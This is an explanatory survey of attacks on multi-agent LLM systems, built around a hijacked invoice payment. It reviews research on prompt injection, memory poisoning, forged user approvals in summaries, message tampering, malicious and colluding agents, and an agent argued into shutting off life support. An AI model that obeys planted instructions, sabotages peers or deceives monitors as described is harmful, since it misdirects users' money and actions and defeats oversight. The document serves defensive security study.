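# Agent manipulation, message corruption and user instruction hijacking: three attack scenarios for multi-agent LLM systems

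## Multi-agent LLM systems and the three attack scenarios

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of two or more software agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), whose outputs affect one another while they work on a task. Splitting a job lets each agent specialise and lets one agent review another's work. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing attacks on such systems, gives two commercial examples: the coding tool Cursor, which runs planner, worker and reviewer agents together, and Salesforce's Agentforce, which coordinates specialised agents for businesses.

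Dividing work among agents gives an attacker several places to interfere. The attacker can change how one agent behaves (agent manipulation), alter a message between agents (message corruption), or get the system to pursue a task that the user never set (user instruction hijacking). These attacks have no standard names, and other authors categorise them differently.

### Agents, messages and topologies

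On its own, an LLM takes in text and produces text. An agent puts the model in a loop with tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives a system message with its role and available tools, followed by the user's task. It writes reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or meets a stopping condition.

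An and colleagues write an agent as A = (π, P, M, T). The policy π is the LLM, which maps the current state to an action. P is the agent's profile, the standing instructions that give it a role, goals and limits. M is its memory and T its set of external tools. When an instruction I arrives, from the user or from another agent, the agent produces a message:

m = π(I, P, M, T)

The system is a directed graph whose nodes are the agents. An edge from one agent to another means that the first can send messages to the second. One agent's m becomes part of the next agent's I, so errors and attacks travel along the same edges as useful work. The final answer comes either from one designated agent or from a step that combines several agents' messages.

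*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of knowledge covering 197 works, defines separate agents as participants that others can address separately. Two separate agents may run on the same model. A planner and a critic that run as steps inside one participant count as a single agent, however many model calls they make. Message corruption in particular requires two addressable participants with a link between them.

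A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chains, trees, complete graphs and randomly connected groups. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the agent before it and sends them only to the agent after it. In a tree, agents under the same parent discuss the problem among themselves and then send the parent a summary. In a complete graph, every agent can send messages to every other, so five agents have twenty directed edges, compared with four in a chain. Yang and colleagues also list rings and stars.

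In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, chooses which agent acts next, reads its report and chooses again. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe this arrangement as a hub with spokes. They contrast it with a round-robin system, which calls its agents in an order the designer fixes at the start. They also distinguish data, the content agents produce, from metadata such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide which agent acts next, so a false error message can redirect the work even when the content is sound.

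Working multi-agent systems vary considerably in structure. In An and colleagues' configuration, MetaGPT passes a software project through five roles in sequence, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer. In LLM Debate, three debaters argue, and then an aggregator writes the answer.

### One wrong payment, produced three ways

Suppose an accounts clerk asks a chain of three agents to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros. A reader agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number from the invoice. A checker agent compares these details with the purchase order, and a payer agent sends the money. The purchase order lists the supplier, the goods and the price but no bank account, so the checker passes the account number on without verifying it. The supplier's account number ends in 17, and an attacker wants the money to go to an account ending in 82 instead.

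The attacker might add a standing rule to the checker's profile to replace the account number on large invoices. The reader sends 17, and the checker receives 17, confirms the price and sends 82. This is agent manipulation, an attack that changes an agent's profile or internal state, or places a hostile agent in the system, so that the agent works for the attacker. In the notation, the checker's P has changed.

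The attacker might instead leave all the agents alone and take control of the link between the reader and the checker. Message corruption is an attack of this kind, which alters the message m after it leaves one agent and before it reaches the next. For example, the reader sends 17 but the checker receives 82.

User instruction hijacking is an attack that makes the system follow the attacker's instruction instead of, or alongside, the user's. An attacker who can reach neither the agents nor the links between them can still write the invoice and include, among its ordinary lines, an instruction to pay a different account. The reader agent passes this instruction on as the task, and the payer agent carries it out. The attack changes I, the input that reaches the reader agent.

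The bank statement is identical in all three cases, but the system's logs differ if each agent records both what it received and what it sent.

| | Agent manipulation | Message corruption | User instruction hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed term | P of the checker | m between reader and checker | I of the reader |
| Account in the reader's sent message | 17 | 17 | 82 |
| Account in the checker's received message | 17 | 82 | 82 |
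| Account in the checker's sent message | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Checker's profile matches the approved copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reader's stated task matches the clerk's request | Yes | Yes | No |

An investigator needs good records to identify the cause from this table. If the system keeps only one log and writes it when messages arrive, a corrupted message looks like a reading error by the first agent. The investigator can detect an altered profile only by comparing it with a trusted copy of the original. The hijacked run is the hardest to spot from message logs alone, because every message arrived as its sender wrote it and every profile is unaltered. The mismatch is between the clerk's request and the task that the reader passed on, so the investigator needs both, along with the invoice.

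An agent's own account of its actions is weaker evidence than a record of what its tools did. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents ask for permission before sensitive actions, includes a scripted attack in which the agent's text describes the expected email but the actual call sends it to the attacker. In another attack, someone replaces the arguments of a tool call after the user has approved them. This resembles message corruption, though the change happens between the approval and the tool. The study judges success by the ledger of what the tools did and ignores the agent's narration.

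### What the notation does and does not settle

An and colleagues use a small triangle to mark any term that an attacker has changed. In their "malicious agent" scenario, the triangle is on P. For "message poison", they apply a function, attacker(·), to the agent's output, which turns a legitimate message into a harmful one. In "adversarial input", the triangle can be on I, M or T, because they count poisoned memory and doctored tool descriptions as inputs.

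The categories used by An and colleagues match the invoice scenarios closely but not exactly. Under the definition above, a checker with false entries in its memory is a case of agent manipulation because its internal state has changed, but An and colleagues would call it adversarial input. Their formula for message poison also puts a triangle on π, which suggests a tampered model, although their prose describes a message changed in transit.

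A corrupted message is an altered m on the reader's side of the link and an altered I on the checker's side. Someone who can inspect only the checker sees the same wrong input whether an attacker rewrote the message, took over the reader or planted text in the invoice. Classifying an attack therefore requires identifying where in the graph the first change occurred.

### Other names for the same attacks

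He et al. had already drawn nearly the same division in February 2025. They distinguished attacks that turn a benign agent malicious, attacks through adversarial inputs, and communication attacks, which leave the agents' profiles and abilities unchanged. Their own Agent-in-the-Middle attack is a communication attack. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) uses the term "tampering" for communication attacks.

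Later surveys classify attacks differently. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, observe that attack names are "used inconsistently across the literature" and sort attacks by the layer of the agent in which the weakness arises. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also sorts attacks by target, with separate groups for identity and discovery, communication, orchestration, memory and tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) has a broad heading, "Agent Manipulation Attacks", that covers poisoned system prompts, single hostile members of a group, and fabricated conversation turns that trick a model into a new task. The last of these would be hijacking in the terms used above.

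*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses the classification most likely to mislead. It sorts attacks into direct, indirect, inter-agent and cascading injection, and studies them in a pipeline much like the invoice example. Six agents analyse company filings, including an orchestrator and a compliance agent that acts as the checker. The paper's "inter-agent injection" is user instruction hijacking that spreads through the system, though the name suggests message corruption. The attacker controls only content that some agent processes, not the agents or the links between them, and the harmful instruction travels inside messages that arrive just as their senders wrote them.

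The table gives the nearest equivalents, few of which are exact. It includes one scheme from *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents.

| Source | Agent manipulation | Message corruption | User instruction hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Malicious agent | Communication attack | Adversarial input |
| An and colleagues | Malicious agent | Message poison | Hijacking, often through adversarial input |
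| Hossain and colleagues | Backdoor, memory poisoning | Message injection | Goal hijacking, indirect prompt injection |
| Paul and Nandy | None | None | Task hijacking, indirect injection, routing manipulation |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Backdoors, memory poisoning | Multi-agent attacks | Prompt injection and action hijacking; goal, task and planning manipulation |

### Hijacking names an effect

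Agent manipulation happens at an agent, and message corruption happens on a link. User instruction hijacking is defined by what happens to the user's task rather than where the attacker interferes, so it can overlap with the other two. In the invoice example, all three runs hijacked the clerk's task, because the clerk asked the system to pay the supplier and it paid the attacker.

An and colleagues handle this by classifying attacks separately by surface (input, agent profile or message) and by objective (hijacking, disruption or exfiltration). Hijacking makes the system depart from the user's instruction and do something the attacker wants, disruption lowers its success at its task, and exfiltration gets it to reveal confidential information. An attacker can pursue any objective from any surface, which gives nine combinations. By the paper's definition, all three invoice attacks are hijackings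 that differ only in surface.

Truong-Le and colleagues similarly separate an attack's cause from its purpose. In their review, they count reported attacks that differ only in wording, victim model or objective as one attack, which gives 284 distinct attacks. They classify an attack as "multi-agent" only if interaction between agents is central to the compromise, so a malicious web page that deceives one agent does not qualify just because that agent is part of a multi-agent system.

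Evaluators also have to define the attacker's goal before they can count successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches that goal. In the invoice system, the goal could be for the checker to approve account 82 or for money to arrive there. The bank could reject the transfer after the checker approves the account, so the same attack can have a different ASR for each goal.

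### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Hijacking through a document relies on prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. In a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) attributes this weakness to LLM applications giving the model data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

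However, some instructions in documents are legitimate. An invoice may ask the payer to quote a reference number, and a good system should do so. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines prompt injection in a way that allows for this. It writes the system's input as a pair (t, u), where t sets the task and u is the other content the system works with. Content in u may supply facts and even guidance on how to do the task, but it cannot by itself authorise a departure from t. A prompt injection is an attacker's instruction, δ, in untrusted content, and adding it does not change what counts as a correct result. Under this definition, the system can quote the reference number as part of the clerk's request, but the invoice alone cannot authorise a change of payee.

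An attack can also work without a planted instruction. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) distinguishes an "instruction path", in which the agent follows a planted command, from a "false-precondition path", in which planted or ambiguous content leads it to treat a false condition as true. An invoice that lists account 82 and says the supplier has changed banks uses the second path. Strictly speaking, this is not a hijacking, because the system is still trying to do what the clerk asked. The money is still lost, however, and a filter that searches for instructions will find none.

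Jailbreaking is a different problem because the user is the attacker. The user words a request to get past the model's safeguards and obtain output that its developer has tried to block. NIST treats jailbreaking as one kind of "direct prompting attack", a class in which the attacker is the system's primary user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a source that the system will read. When NIST issued an earlier edition of its taxonomy, the software developer Simon Willison objected that it had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

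For multi-agent systems, the practical difference is who is harmed. Triedman and colleagues stress that the user is an unwitting victim of their attacks. They also distinguish indirect prompt injection, which they say works on one agent's reasoning, from control-flow hijacking, which changes which agents the system calls and what it tells them to do. If the invoice system had an orchestrator, a document posing as an error report from the checker might lead the orchestrator to skip the check and send the job straight to the payer, without any agent acting outside its role.

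### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attack can start. An external adversary, such as a fraudster who writes the invoice, controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary, such as an employee who submits a fake invoice for payment, works through an authorised user interface. A member adversary, such as a dishonest vendor that supplies and runs the checker, controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router or their store of common records.

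The three scenarios do not always match the three attacker positions, although in the invoice example hijacking pairs with the external position, manipulation with the member position and corruption with the infrastructure position. An outsider's document can end up in an agent's memory and change how the agent behaves from then on. The attacker in He and colleagues' study intercepts only the messages addressed to one agent, and knows neither the topology nor which models the agents run on. This attacker controls no agent or shared component, only a stretch of network, but Yang and colleagues group this kind of interception with attacks by members and infrastructure adversaries.

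They also warn that an attacker's position alone does not determine what the attacker can do. A threat model, which states what the attacker controls, knows and wants, must also specify the attacker's capabilities and persistence, and which party and property need protection. For example, an attacker who can only read traffic on the message router can learn the supplier's account number but not change it.

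## Why agents act on what other agents tell them

An altered profile, message or document does damage only when an agent acts on it. In the invoice system, the money moves only when the payer agent, which has never seen the invoice, acts on what the checker sent. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that current systems often assume a baseline of trust between agents. All three attacks depend on this trust, which conflates three separate questions.

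### Identity, truth and authority

Suppose the payer receives a request in the checker's name to send 4,200 euros to account 82. The payer needs to know who sent the request, whether account 82 belongs to the supplier, and whether the sender is allowed to request the payment.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The checker may have sent the message but taken the wrong account number from a doctored invoice. An attacker on the link could forge a message from the checker that gives the correct account, 17. The reader agent could correctly report account 17 but also tell the payer to skip the purchase-order check, which the reader has no authority to waive. The clerk has the authority to order payments but can still mistype an account number.

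Each question needs its own evidence. A cryptographic signature can establish who sent a message, a supplier record outside the chain can confirm the account, and a rule about which agent may order what can settle whether the sender has the authority to make the request. In user instruction hijacking, the identity check often succeeds because a genuine agent with the right permissions makes the request on an outsider's behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

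Agents often do not check whether someone has the authority to instruct them. In live trials published as *Agents of Chaos* (by a different team from Truong-Le and colleagues, whose review has the same title), people gave instructions to agents they did not own. The agents carried out most of these requests, including one that disclosed 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. The requesters were people, but there is no obvious reason why an agent that does not check a stranger's authority would check another agent's.

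### One stream of text

LLMs receive data and instructions in the same stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Messages from other agents arrive in that stream too. Tags divide it into roles, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. For example, a model should treat a web page that arrives as tool output as information and never follow instructions in it.

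In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation in which the tags and writing style didn't match. In gpt-oss-20b, the classifier gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, even though the text was inside the user's tags.

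This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% when it measured the most.

The five roles are system, user, the model's reasoning, its reply, and tool output. None is meant for messages from other agents, so a designer has to put such a message into a role meant for something else. If it goes in as a user turn, it gains the user's authority. If it goes in as tool output, the model should not obey it, even though the receiving agent may have been set up only to follow such messages.

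### Names that anyone can type

Even a sound system of roles fails if the surrounding software discards them. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied coding agents that run out of context space and replace their conversation with a summary. Some programs first turn the conversation into plain text and mark each speaker with a text label. An attacker can write the user's label into a file or web page, followed by a made-up approval. The summarizer then copies the approval into the list of things the user wants, as it would a real one.

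In five programs that work this way (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands), the forged approval became a user instruction in 87–100% of trials. It never did in four others (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which store each speaker's role in a separate field. Codex and Continue summaries often included the forged command too, but as something the agent had read in a document. The model worked correctly in both groups, and the code that prepared its input caused the difference.

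These were single agents leaving notes to read later. A multi-agent system has the same weakness if it pastes all messages into one transcript with a name before each.

### Missing origins and assumed checks

Summaries can also lose information when nobody has forged anything. The reader might record that "the invoice gives account 82, not yet confirmed", and a summary might shorten this to "supplier's account: 82". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss. A later agent can still read the claim but can no longer tell whether it came from a document, another model's inference or an authorised policy.

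*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often this happens with no attacker present. Each test began with a claim, marked as unverified, that someone had authorised an action. Summarizers lost the unverified status in 10–13% of outputs. When models compressed the claim into a short memory note, Mistral-7B lost that status in 36% of notes and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%.

Hu also tested how the next agent acts on the shortened claim. A monitor had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions when the note marked the authorisation as unverified, 60% when the note left out its status, and 61% when the note marked it as verified. Qwen2.5-14B went from 9% to 98% when the "unverified" mark was left out, and adding a "verified" mark made almost no difference. Both monitors treated a claim with no stated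 status as if someone had already checked it.

Other monitors approved risky actions even with the warning in place, and Mistral-7B approved all of them. Removing the warning had a smaller effect on plainly harmful requests, where average approval across nine models rose from 22.5% to 29.8%. The invoice is closer to the first set, since paying a supplier is normal and only the missing confirmation makes it dangerous. The checker has confirmed only the price, but the payer treats the account number as confirmed too.

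The damage may not show immediately. In one test with Qwen2.5-3B in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), only 8.3% of attacks reached their goal right away, but in 99% of cases the agent's memory had rewritten outside content into a form that carried more authority and could be used later.

### The same command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command from one source will accept it from another. The command installed malware that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. In the direct route, the researchers sent the command to an agent as a user's message. In the retrieval route, they hid it in a document that the agent looked up in response to an innocent question. In the peer route, one agent retrieved the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had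 access to a terminal and ran it.

The latest version reports that attacks through a peer agent compromised all 18 models tested: four from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, three Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, four from Mistral, two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek-R1 variant. Some accounts cite a figure of about 82%, which comes from an earlier version with 17 models.

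| Route | Earlier version: models compromised | Latest version: models compromised | Latest version: successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieval | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The rise is partly due to scoring. In the latest version, the researchers tried six prompts on each model by each route and counted the model as compromised if any prompt succeeded. Adding two models and dropping one cannot explain the change in the peer route, because Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B had all resisted that route earlier and now ran the malware on at least four of the six prompts. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to produce that result, so the prompts, the set-up or chance must also have played a part.

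The last column counts every pairing of model and prompt in the paper's appendix. By that count, the peer route's success rate was only seven percentage points higher than the direct route's. The peer route worked more often on six models, equally often on seven and less often on five. The biggest gains were on cautious models. Llama 4 refused all six direct prompts but ran four when a peer sent the command, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four.

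Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of trust, because it changed more than the sender. In the direct and retrieval routes, the command came with a pushy message with instructions to run it without asking for confirmation. In the peer route, the second agent received the bare command and was instructed in its system message to expect requests from other agents. A model that reacts to suspicious wording might run the bare command regardless of who sent it. The results do show that passing a request through another agent can remove the signs that would have made a model refuse.

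### Changing only the apparent sender

Several experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by keeping the message fixed while varying its stated source. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave agents drafts with wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly on their own. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. Without a draft, the figure was 1.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern at lower rates, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) varied the speaker from nobody to a panel of expert professors and found that most conformity does not depend on having a speaker.

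A label can have more influence if it gives the receiver a reason to believe the content. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a stated record of reliability influenced Qwen3.5-9B more than stated status did. Presenting a text as the model's own earlier answer had an especially large effect, around 40 times that of moving the text elsewhere in the prompt.

These studies concern answers to questions, so they mainly show what agents accept as true. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) turned to authority and tested whether an attacker could argue an agent out of its assigned duty. The agent ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat, with instructions to keep four crew members alive. After six routine shifts, the attacker began inserting text into the agent's incoming data, arguing over many further shifts that keeping the crew alive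 was not this agent's job. The attacker could not tamper with the sensors or the equipment.

The system prompt described the channel carrying the attack text in one of four ways: as the source of the agent's own assignment ("trusted"), as communication from a peer, as unverified text that didn't count as an order ("untrusted"), or as text whose status the agent should judge for itself ("unlabeled"). Within each scenario, the attack text was byte-for-byte identical under all four descriptions. The table shows how often the agent shut down life support.

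| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabeled | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original prompt | 16 of 16 | 10 of 20 | Not tested | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6, three variants | 1 of 33 | Not tested | 0 of 24 | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support in 13 runs. The groups are small, and Habdank calculates that zero shutdowns in six runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The models did not all face the same attack scenarios, so the table is better for comparing channels within a model than for ranking models. Grok 4.7 described its surroundings as a simulation in five of six runs under both the trusted and the peer description, so this cannot explain the gap between the two.

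When Grok 4.7 refused the message from a peer, it wrote that the text had "no command badge". The trusted description gave the request that authority. Habdank also ran a harmless version of the attack, which asked the agent only to skip a redundant check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one.

Habdank's results suggest that models don't obey other agents simply because they are agents. On Grok 4.7, calling the sender a peer was as protective as calling it untrusted. The danger is greatest when an attacker gets into a channel that the system's own instructions tell an agent to obey. Many multi-agent systems include such instructions, since a worker agent's profile normally tells it to do what the orchestrator asks.

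### The cost of refusing

An agent that rejected every request from other agents would be safe from these attacks but useless. Delegation saves work only if the agent that receives a result can use it without producing it again. If the paying agent had to reread the invoice and repeat the price check, the clerk might as well use one agent.

General suspicion also blocks safe actions. In Hu's pipeline, monitors that could see the "unverified" mark approved almost none of the risky actions, but they also refused many of the 16 safe ones: 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and all of them for Qwen2.5-14B. After ordinary summarizing had removed the mark, they refused no safe actions and approved 57–81% of the risky ones. The warning made the monitors more cautious without making them better at telling safe actions from risky ones. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes a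 similar problem with a gate that demanded authorisation but had no reliable record of where memories came from. The gate stopped attacks, but it also blocked harmless actions that the user had confirmed.

An agent can rely on other agents for some things and not others. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the peer attack on three models after replacing the terminal with a tool that could only test a network connection. The second agent still did what the first asked, but it used only the network address from the message, and the attack failed. The attack worked on all three models when the tool was a file-search program that could also run other commands. In the invoice system, the payer could likewise accept the supplier's name and the amount from the checker, but take the account number only from a supplier record that no other agent can edit.

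## Agent manipulation: changing how one agent behaves

If the payer takes the account number from a protected supplier record, a manipulated checker can no longer redirect the money to account 82. It can still approve an invoice for goods that never arrived, or hold back a genuine one for weeks. These attacks work because the checker's job is to make such judgements, so the other agents have to rely on it.

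### Ways to gain control of an agent

The most direct way to change an agent's behavior is to rewrite its profile, which requires write access to wherever the operator keeps it. An attacker can also supply a whole agent. For example, a vendor that hosts the checker only needs to have it admitted to the system and doesn't need access to the operator's machines. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of attack to become more common as protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent let systems combine agents from unverified sources.

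Poisoning an agent's memory takes less access. The attacker only has to get the agent to read and save some text, such as a line in an old invoice saying that the supplier's deliveries need no confirmation. Yang and colleagues point out that stored material can later affect agents that took no part in the original interaction. Attackers can use tool descriptions in a similar way. An agent reads them to decide which tool to use and how, so whoever publishes a tool can put misleading guidance in its description without having access to the agent.

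Finally, an attacker can change an agent's behaviour while it is running. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, did this with only an ordinary user's access. They first asked the agents to introduce themselves, which revealed their roles and connections. They then sent a prompt that gave the agents harmful traits suited to the system's field, to be activated by a trigger in a later task. By the eighth round of interaction, the attack success rate was 99.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91.2% with GPT-4 Turbo, 77.1% with GPT-4o and 28.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using the information about roles and connections made the agents cooperate better on harmful tasks, but a standard jailbreak template that didn't use it succeeded almost as often. The method is close to jailbreaking because the attacker is the user, but it changed how the agents behaved without anyone editing their profiles.

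### What a malicious agent can see and do

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) defines the attacker more precisely than most papers. It studies hop-by-hop delegation, which has no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of the task it can, adds its result to a record of completed work, and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. The last agent answers the user.

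One agent is malicious, either from the moment it joins or because someone compromised it at runtime. It sees the user's original task, the names and advertised skills of the other agents, and any work they have passed to it. It cannot see the whole topology, the other agents' memories or the messages they send one another. It can send any message to any agent or to the user, ignore a task, or delay it for any length of time. It cannot forge a message from another agent, alter other agents or their connections, or collude with other malicious agents.

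Even with the limit on forgery, a malicious agent can delete or rewrite what earlier agents reported, because the record of completed work travels with the task. It then passes the altered record on under its own name. The effect resembles message corruption, but the attacker is already part of the system and doesn't need to break into a link between agents.

Laws and colleagues tested these attacks on AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system, using teams of four agents. The tasks were 20 puzzles in which each agent held only some of the necessary facts. They ran each puzzle five times, with one randomly chosen agent malicious in each run. The table shows how often attacks on the answer succeeded.

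| What the malicious agent does | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Gets another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Tampers with the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

These percentages cover only tasks that the system had solved without an attacker, and only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached that agent in 69–74% of runs, so a false intermediate result spoiled about a third of all the runs that should have succeeded, and a wrong final answer spoiled about 71%. The Qwen figures are less reliable because that model succeeded in only 38 of 100 runs without an attack. Its 86% for false intermediate results is based on about 21 runs.

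The less reliable attacks are also harder to trace. When an agent gets another agent to give the user a wrong answer, that answer appears under the other agent's name rather than its own. This indirect attack fell short of 100% success because honest agents sometimes noticed the falsehood and gave the right answer anyway.

A malicious agent can also do harm without giving false information about the task. One attack always passed the work to the least capable of the other agents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this multiplied the number of steps by 6.7 and the running time by 2.7, and accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. With Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose slightly, from 38% to 43%, probably because the extra steps gave the agents more chances to share information. Another attack padded the task with irrelevant text, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol's input tokens to 7.7 times the normal level. Input tokens largely determine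 what the operator pays.

Agents also gave away information when another agent in the system asked for it. Malicious agents recovered 94% of the relevant stored memories from a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, measured by overlap with the original text, and 55% from a Qwen3.8-27B agent, which refused more often. Requests for the system prompt recovered only 1% from GPT-6.1 Sol. Laws and colleagues attribute this to training against such disclosure, which evidently did not protect memories.

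This model excludes impersonation and collusion, but real attackers may manage both. Hossain and colleagues note that agents often identify one another from conversational context and role descriptions, which an attacker can fake. Collusion defeats cross-checking. If the attacker controls both the reader and the checker, the payer sees two agents agree, but the checker's confirmation adds nothing to the reader's report.

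### AutoTransform: a faulty agent that looks normal

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2024) introduces AutoTransform, which uses a language model to turn an agent's normal profile into a faulty one. The model identifies the task the profile assigns, lists ways to get that task wrong without other agents noticing, and writes these into the profile while keeping the agent's original functions. A coder, for example, still writes code and reports to the same agents, but some of the code is wrong.

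Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating text, and judging other models' answers. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat systems (where every agent talks to every other), and 5.5% in hierarchical systems. These figures appear to combine results from AutoTransform and AutoInject, a companion method that puts errors into messages instead of profiles.

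The ranking is more reliable than the figures. It was the same for both methods and both models, but the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems, well above 5.5%. The comparison covers only two systems of each kind, and one linear system and one flat system attempted only the coding task, where errors did the most damage. Huang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though. In a hierarchy, a higher-level agent sees several answers to the same problem and can discard a bad one. The invoice system is linear, and nobody reviews the checker's work.

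AutoTransform did more damage with the stronger model, cutting performance by 11.4% on GPT-3.5 and 18.2% on GPT-4o. Faulty GPT-3.5 agents tended to stop following their instructions to make mistakes once other agents asked for corrections, while GPT-4o agents kept to their altered profiles. The faulty agents could also persuade reviewers to approve bad work. In one example, the system caught an error in some code but accepted the same code when it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. All six systems were susceptible to such comments.

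These agents only did their own jobs badly. Later tests gave hostile agents tools to misuse, accomplices and training in persuasion.

### TAMAS: saboteurs, contradiction and collusion

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built a benchmark around five systems of four agents each, working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each type of attack has 50 test cases. Three types involve compromised agents:

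- A Byzantine agent returns false or arbitrary results, or none at all.
- Contradicting agents are two agents with similar jobs that give conflicting advice.
- Colluding agents are two agents that coordinate to carry out a harmful action.

TAMAS also includes an "impersonation" attack, in which the user's request falsely claims that someone in authority, such as an administrator, has approved it. This worked in 82% of cases on average in one configuration. No agent impersonates another, so the attack belongs with attacks on the user's instruction.

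Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 2.0 Flash models, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Mixtral-8x7B, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran all ten in AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, using three configurations: Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator; Round Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order; and Swarm, in which each agent chooses the next agent to act. They also ran seven of the models in two configurations of a second framework, CrewAI. The table gives the mean success rate across the ten models in AutoGen, with the range in brackets.

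| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agent | 44% (20–60%) | 47% (26–66%) | 47% (28–70%) |
| Contradicting agents | 10% (4–18%) | 23% (16–32%) | 14% (4–32%) |
| Colluding agents | 4% (2–12%) | 13% (6–34%) | 3% (0–8%) |

The two attacks have different standards for success, so their success rates don't establish that one Byzantine agent is more dangerous than two colluding agents. A Byzantine agent succeeds if it misleads the system or the task fails. Colluding agents succeed only if both use the attacker's tool. With GPT-4o in Round Robin, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%, and one may be enough to cause harm.

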